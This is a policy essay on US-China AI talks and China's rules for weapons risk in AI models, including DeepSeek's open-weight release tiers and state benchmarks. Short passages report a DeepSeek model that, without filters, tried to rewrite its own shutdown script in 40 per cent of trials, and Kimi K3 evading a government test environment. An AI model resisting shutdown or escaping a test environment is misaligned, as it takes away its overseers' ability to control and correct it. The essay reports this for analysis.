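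Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* welcomed the prospect of ending a two-year freeze. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

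A company's weapons safeguards have much the same purpose. But if both sides took Bessent's aim literally, the protocol would have to deal with open-weight releases, which Chinese developers depend on far more than their American competitors do.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry described the purpose more broadly on 19 May, saying that two major AI powers should work together on the technology's development and governance. The Next Web observed that the governments had not publicly agreed on what their guardrails would cover. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* counted AI among the important issues the summit addressed only lightly.

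On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). On September 24, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). By September 26, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced a formal dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

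The two governments went from proposal to agreement in less than a week, faster than most companies revise their safety policies, which shows that states can act quickly when two leaders want them to. The two governments were also quick because they settled so little. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, covers AI in three sentences. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up the channel. The item on AI mentions neither weapons nor the non-state actors Bessent had in mind in May.

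The White House used nearly the same words but called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

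In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two governments' public discussions have come to the work of a safety framework. If American and Chinese testers agreed on what makes a good biology test, each could better understand the other's results. But such a test is sensitive, and either government might suspect the other's reasons for wanting it.

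The incident channel could help with biological weapons too. Suppose thieves copied the weights of a restricted American model that could design dangerous viruses, and investigators traced the copy to a criminal group in Asia. Washington could warn Beijing within hours. But the company would first have to notice the theft and tell its government, so the channel depends on the monitoring that developers describe in their own policies. The governments would also use it only after something had gone wrong. By 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

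In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source, reported a wider agreement on managing AI safety. In his narrower account, Bessent spoke of "major military actions" and described no separate session of the dialogue. The agreement he described extends the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to other military decisions, but it does not address commercial models' answers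 to users.

### The question put to Guo Jiakun

Two days after the September announcement, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether a bilateral mechanism, which looked closer to the American approach, marked a shift in China's position, and whether it could be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China consistently holds that the UN should be the main channel and is also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) carried a Xinhua version in which he said China was willing to do so through the dialogue "and other channels".

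Guo did not directly answer either question, but his reply is consistent with earlier Chinese documents, which had accepted the G20 and APEC alongside the UN. The September text does not take any task away from the UN.

The dialogue is harder to reconcile with China's objection to exclusive groups, because it includes only two governments. Whether it conflicts with that objection probably depends on whether the two countries only talk to each other or start making rules for everyone else. An exchange of incident reports falls far short of making such rules. But Bessent had said in May that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". If the dialogue produced a testing standard on those terms and other countries had to accept it, China would have helped to create the kind of arrangement it criticises.

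Bilateral talks have also produced more on weapons than UN talks have. China and the United States made their nuclear commitment in Lima, without the other 191 UN members, and by Bessent's account they extended it in Shenzhen. This makes sense because only the countries that own the weapons can promise how they will use them. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, since companies in the same two countries build most of them. James Lewis made a similar case for starting small in his article on biological weapons.

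Outside analysts disagree more about what the dialogue can achieve than about whether it breaks with the UN. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* predicted that a formal channel would run alongside the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, but would not yet be part of them. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Fudan authors were more hopeful. They listed biological weapons among the dangers that give both countries an interest in keeping powerful models from terrorists, and thought regular communication was valuable even while wider cooperation was out of reach.

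Graylin found in Shanghai that Chinese authorities were unlikely to support proposals about AI escaping human control, but might be more open to joint work against people who misuse AI in cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. That would improve the prospects for Bessent's original aim, though the two governments have not yet agreed on a text.

### The declaration on military AI

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 signed its declaration. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, neither China nor the United States signed. Both had endorsed the call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States had endorsed the text of the second.

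Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role, so he supported much of what such declarations contain. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, wrote that China refused because it doubted vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance. Jin also wrote that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop it. This reason has little to do with who makes the rules, and Jin gives a very similar one for the American refusal.

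The declaration concerned how armed forces use AI, so signing it would not have changed any developer's weapons safeguards. The refusals are more useful as evidence about the governments that Chinese critics want to entrust with such decisions. Both declined a voluntary text with no inspections, partly, according to Jin, because neither could verify whether the other complied. A binding rule on commercial models would face the same problem. Jin also observed that AI develops much faster than governments write rules, the same argument that defenders of company frameworks make against treaties.

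### A British proposal for the G20

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

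The G20 would be a useful compromise between talks limited to two countries and a forum of all 193 UN member states. Its members include China, the United States and the European Union, which together have jurisdiction over nearly every leading developer, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. China has named the G20 as an acceptable place to work on AI rules, and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen are close to Burnham's first principle. Independent checks would also directly address the accountability objection if they covered a developer's biological thresholds as well as its general procedures.

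The United States is the more obvious obstacle to a G20 compact. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump had rejected global regulation of AI eleven days earlier. A compact he could sign might contain little more than a statement that humans should stay in charge.

According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Parliament could place duties on a company that works in London, as Google DeepMind does, without consulting any other country. If it waits for the G20 to agree on a universal rule, it will delay a national law that could apply to a model sooner.

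### Whether any of it reaches a model

None of these agreements requires a developer to test a model for help with weapons, and none allows anyone to stop a release. The governments that have intervened over a particular model did so alone, as the US government did when it suspended Fable 5 under its export laws. Company frameworks and national laws have had much more effect on individual models than diplomacy has.

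Some of the gap exists because the intergovernmental efforts are new. In early December 2026, WAICO was less than five months old and the formal China–US dialogue was a little over two months old. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and first applied its stronger protections against biological risk in May 2025, twenty months later. It would be unfair to expect two rival governments to move faster than one company writing its own rules.

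The limits of the UN bodies have less to do with their age than with their design. The General Assembly gave the scientific panel no authority over developers, so it would still have none after ten years of excellent reports. The talks between China and the United States are also older than their new name suggests. Officials first met in 2024, but a change of government in Washington then halted the talks for two years. Company frameworks can also change suddenly, but no company has yet dropped one because of an election.

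The talks have been no more open to outsiders than the companies have. Anthropic published its test results for Mythos 5 and its reasons for treating the model as it did. Chinese and American officials summed up their September agreement on AI in three sentences, and the details of the Shenzhen agreement come from Bessent's television interview. A health minister in Kenya who wanted to know how well the world was protected against AI-assisted biological weapons would learn more from Anthropic than from the talks, although she has no vote in either. The accountability objection applies to governments as well, even though they often need secrecy to negotiate.

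Graylin heard several ideas in Shanghai that could give the talks more substance. Multiple Chinese contacts said, without prompting, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. Speakers at a session on cooperation suggested that the two countries could keep their different laws but agree on common terms for incidents, a reporting format and severity levels, and recognise each other's tests. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries.

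For biological weapons, a shared scale of seriousness would be the most valuable of these. Each government would have to decide in advance which model capabilities warrant telling the other side, which is close to agreeing on a capability threshold. Chinese contacts told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Graylin was concerned that the United States lacks the officials to carry out such a technical arrangement and the political support to sustain it.

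## How China handles weapons risk from its own AI models

Each side doubts that the other would honour an agreement, and American officials can check their doubts against how Beijing treats its own developers. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun touched on this on 15 September 2026, when he answered a question about both weapons and the American slowdown proposal. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026) reports that a reporter asked how China assesses the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. Guo's remark that no single country or enterprise can find a solution alone is therefore more relevant to weapons than it would be if he had only been commenting on American executives. But he first mentioned China's own laws, policies and ethical rules, along with version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, and did not say what any of them does about biology.

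### Promises through an industry alliance

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu, endorsed AI Safety Commitments launched by the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the industry ministry's think tank CAICT. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies agreed to fund safety teams, have testers attack their models, protect data and make outside oversight easier. The commitments put less emphasis on risk thresholds than those from the Seoul summit. A company could probably keep all of them without setting a limit on how much help its models may give with a pathogen.

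Nobody can enforce the commitments, but CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they tested with. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to two American company frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Referring Chinese firms to these frameworks is compatible with Guo's view that companies can't manage alone, but not with the stronger claim that company frameworks are no basis for anything.

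The companies' promises became slightly more relevant to weapons in July 2025, when China's AI safety association held a session to update them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote a new promise to assess the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" and read it as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in December also joined.

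Chinese AI developers have published little that outsiders can check. Concordia AI surveyed thirteen of them and found that only three had published any risk evaluation results. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the findings. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, never published the thresholds it had promised in Seoul, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

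### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. For biology, the red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Zhang and colleagues report that developers are to measure this partly with two public sets of biology questions.

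This has the same structure as an American safety framework and some of the same problems. A good textbook also lowers barriers a little, so someone has to decide how far a model may lower them. Question sets measure what a model knows, which the laboratory trial with novices suggests is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with its help.

In a technical report that month, the Shanghai laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic had reasoned similarly two months earlier when it strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4.

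These lines do not bind any company, but the people who wrote them have some influence over the rules that might. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and made Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, its chair. At the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating the risks of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's published priorities for 2026 include AI agents, safety filters and data protection, but none is specifically about weapons.

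### DeepSeek's rule for open weights

None of the twelve developers on METR's list of published safety policies was Chinese. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy draws on the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice lists almost the same risks but adds radiological and nuclear weapons, so European law may have had some influence on DeepSeek.

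DeepSeek decides whether to offer a model through its own website and API separately from whether to publish the weights, so approval for the hosted service doesn't count as approval for open release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company will test every model intended for open release without the hosted version's filters, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

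| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

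According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities if the risk is too high. For weapons, this is better than releasing everything. DeepSeek is also right to test without the filters, though a stricter test would also remove the refusals trained into the model.

The tiers have a serious weakness because they depend on what other developers have released. If a rival publishes an open-weight model that can help a beginner grow a dangerous bacterium, and DeepSeek then builds one that is slightly worse at it, the new model is L1 for biology. Unless the ordinary assessment identifies the problem, DeepSeek can publish the weights without a red-line analysis or committee vote. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses about competitors have the same weakness.

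The accountability objection also applies almost unchanged to DeepSeek. The company chooses the red line, does the testing and records the safety margin internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law and product, and invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) calls DeepSeek's document an internal policy. In the Chinese article, 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

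Other Chinese developers restricted releases in 2026 too. AI Safety in China reported in September that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot's Kimi models had new limits on help with cyberattacks. A staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them, so it is most useful when the weights are released last.

### What regulators check before a launch

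The Chinese state has much more power over AI companies than their voluntary promises suggest. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, legally require a company whose public service could influence opinion to register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. The company has to show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, competes fairly, respects people's rights, and is transparent and reliable.

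TC260's Basic Security Requirements, a standard from April 2025, turn these aims into a list of 31 risks that the assessment must cover. Zhang and colleagues group them under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A model that explained how to spread anthrax might well fail the assessment on content safety. But developers do not have to measure how much their models would help someone trying to make a weapon, whereas under a frontier safety framework they would.

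In a February 2024 draft of the same standard, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and malware. The final standard does not require tests of dangerous abilities, but Zhang and colleagues treat the draft as a precedent for adding them.

Chinese regulators can keep an AI service closed until it passes their checks, a system that Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls a "release gate". But the checks do not yet test for the right things where weapons are concerned, and the system is much less suited to open-weight models. An article in *Science* with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, cited by Zhang and colleagues, describes exemptions for open source as part of China's regulatory approach. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji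 University, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track where they spread. They do not think such models urgently need regulation yet, but they want a permanent assessment centre in case the models suddenly become much more capable.

The table shows how much force each Chinese instrument has and what it does about weapons.

| Instrument | Issued by | Force | Treatment of weapons |
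|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Internet regulator | Binding | No specific test |
| Basic Security Requirements, 2025 | TC260 | Recommended standard that gives the pre-launch assessment its content | Named in a 2024 draft, no test of uplift in the final version |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | TC260 | Guidance | Version 2.0 lists knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk |
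| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Industry alliance, then the AI safety association | Voluntary | General promise on abuse in frontier fields |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Model for developers to adopt | Yellow and red lines |
| Systemic risk policy, 2026 | DeepSeek | The company's own promise | Tiers for chemical and biological risk |

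Framework 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility for safety and the government the job of supervising them. Companies are supposed to build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Government departments write the rules and standards and improve monitoring and assessment. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, though it also wants prompt action against risks to national security and human survival. The framework has separate guidelines for those who develop models, deploy applications, run them and use them.

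Supervision is the weaker half of this arrangement, as officials admit. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, told state media that regular professional tests were urgently needed to check safety filters and to look for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components (央广网). Without routine tests of the filters, a regulator cannot know whether a company is meeting its main responsibility.

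The framework also covers people who download open models. In the state television interview with Wen Yuheng, which 华侨网 reprinted, the interviewer said the framework sets out prohibited uses. These prohibitions may restrain a company that wants to stay on good terms with regulators, but a terrorist would ignore them, and Beijing can't enforce them against most of the people who download Chinese models abroad.

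Officials seem to be taking biology more seriously. The regulator's warning about AI and biology became public on 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 published Framework 3.0 and five days before the reporter's question to Guo. Chinese guidance often becomes a standard, so the warning could lead to a test in the filing rules, but it does not itself oblige developers to do anything.

### Test results from China

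CAICT has come closest to official testing for misuse. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code out of a model, which is close to a measure of uplift, though for cyberattacks rather than weapons of mass destruction.

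In February 2026 CAICT added "misuse in dangerous domains" to its AI Safety Benchmark, along with deception and loss of control. Its first results of the year covered AI agents that run on personal devices. Concordia AI found that the tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark and that it was unclear when the rest would follow. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so readers could not tell which ones were dangerous. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described another state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. No Chinese government body appears to have published a figure for how much any Chinese model helps with a biological or chemical weapon.

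Concordia AI has tried to fill the gap with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates models independently of their developers. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Safeguards can improve while risk rises, because a model may refuse more often and still be more dangerous when it complies. Changes to the platform may also explain some of the rise. Since the platform tracks loss of control as well as misuse, the severalfold rise is not evidence that biological risk grew by the same amount.

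A Concordia AI test of a DeepSeek model in November shows how much protection can depend on filters that stay with the provider when users download a model. Without the provider's filters, the model tried in 40 per cent of trials to rewrite the script that would shut it down, compared with 12 per cent with them. The test did not involve weapons, and filters may work better or worse against questions about toxins. But better safeguards against misuse offer less assurance for open-weight models than for closed ones, unless developers build them in so deeply that users can't remove them.

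One advantage of open weights for accountability is that researchers anywhere can test a downloaded model without asking the developer, whereas METR's staff need Anthropic's permission for their access. DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions that Moonshot's Kimi K3 evaded a British government test environment in August. It also notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments and envisage independent experts auditing open models, though China has not proposed placing evaluators inside companies. If testing after release reveals a weapons risk, it is too late to withdraw the model.

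### A proposal to make company frameworks compulsory

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want Beijing to adopt the frontier safety framework and give it legal force. They start from China's emergency law, which divides disaster response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. In February 2025 the government added AI to the risks that officials should watch for under its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Prevention and monitoring have to be in place before anything goes wrong. A framework with thresholds provides both, because the developer decides in advance what it will do when a threshold is reached and keeps testing to see whether one has been. Zhang and colleagues compare this to building codes that require fire resistance, as opposed to fire escapes.

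They propose two additions to the filing system. A developer would have to keep a safety framework on file that sets several thresholds beyond its current model's abilities and lists the protections it would add at each. The security assessment would also have to test for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the Shanghai laboratory's test suite. The government could let companies choose their thresholds, as California does, or prescribe protections itself. A future AI law could give the arrangement a firmer legal basis.

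They want compulsion partly because Anthropic decided in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. They see this as a sign that voluntary commitments may not last, so they agree with Chinese critics that company frameworks are weak, but they conclude that the frameworks should be put under a regulator without waiting for the United Nations.

Zhang and colleagues concede that tests can miss unforeseen dangers, that companies left to govern themselves may hide or underreport problems, and that officials may impose rigid rules. The filing system was built for public services, so unless Beijing extended it to the publication of model weights, a developer could meet every requirement for its chatbot and still post a dangerous model for anyone to download.

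### Whether Beijing contradicts itself

Critics say that Beijing calls for strict international rules while letting its own developers decide how dangerous a model may be. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that American leaders will not take China's appeals seriously as long as leading Chinese developers have worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. It argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as California's would make those appeals more credible. The criticism fits DeepSeek less well now that the company has a policy, but its summary is voluntary, and the essay asks for binding law.

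A defender of Beijing can answer that Chinese companies do not really govern themselves, because the state can refuse to register their models, rewrite their duties or shut down their services. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, Chinese regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. On this view, China can trust companies with the first round of testing at home and reject company rules for the world without contradicting itself, because nobody supervises companies globally.

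I think this defence works against the charge of hypocrisy in principle.

Guo never ruled out a role for companies in safety, and Framework 3.0 gives them a large one under supervision. The defence is much weaker in practice for weapons, because the state has not yet used its power to require the relevant tests. The OpenClaw restrictions covered institutions that Beijing controls directly and did not affect copies elsewhere.

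The US government can also compel American companies, as when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Californian and European law currently requires more of developers on weapons risk than Chinese law does, but China's system is stricter about what chatbots may tell the Chinese public.

Supervision by Beijing also does little for people in other countries. When DeepSeek publishes a model, laboratories and criminals in Nairobi can download it the same day. DeepSeek has then decided how much biological risk Kenyans should accept, just as a company in San Francisco does, and Kenyans have no more say over the Chinese internet regulator than over the California legislature. The legitimacy objection therefore applies to Chinese open-weight releases at least as strongly as to American closed models, which their developers can still correct or withdraw.

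Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech encouraged open source but also demanded that AI remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. Analysts told Shen (2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*) that tighter rules might be imminent as Chinese models caught up with the leading ones. AI Safety in China judged that the AI export controls China introduced in the autumn did not mean the end of open weights.

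A strict rule would be expensive for Chinese developers. But China would not need a treaty or American agreement to make them test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons before they publish its weights.
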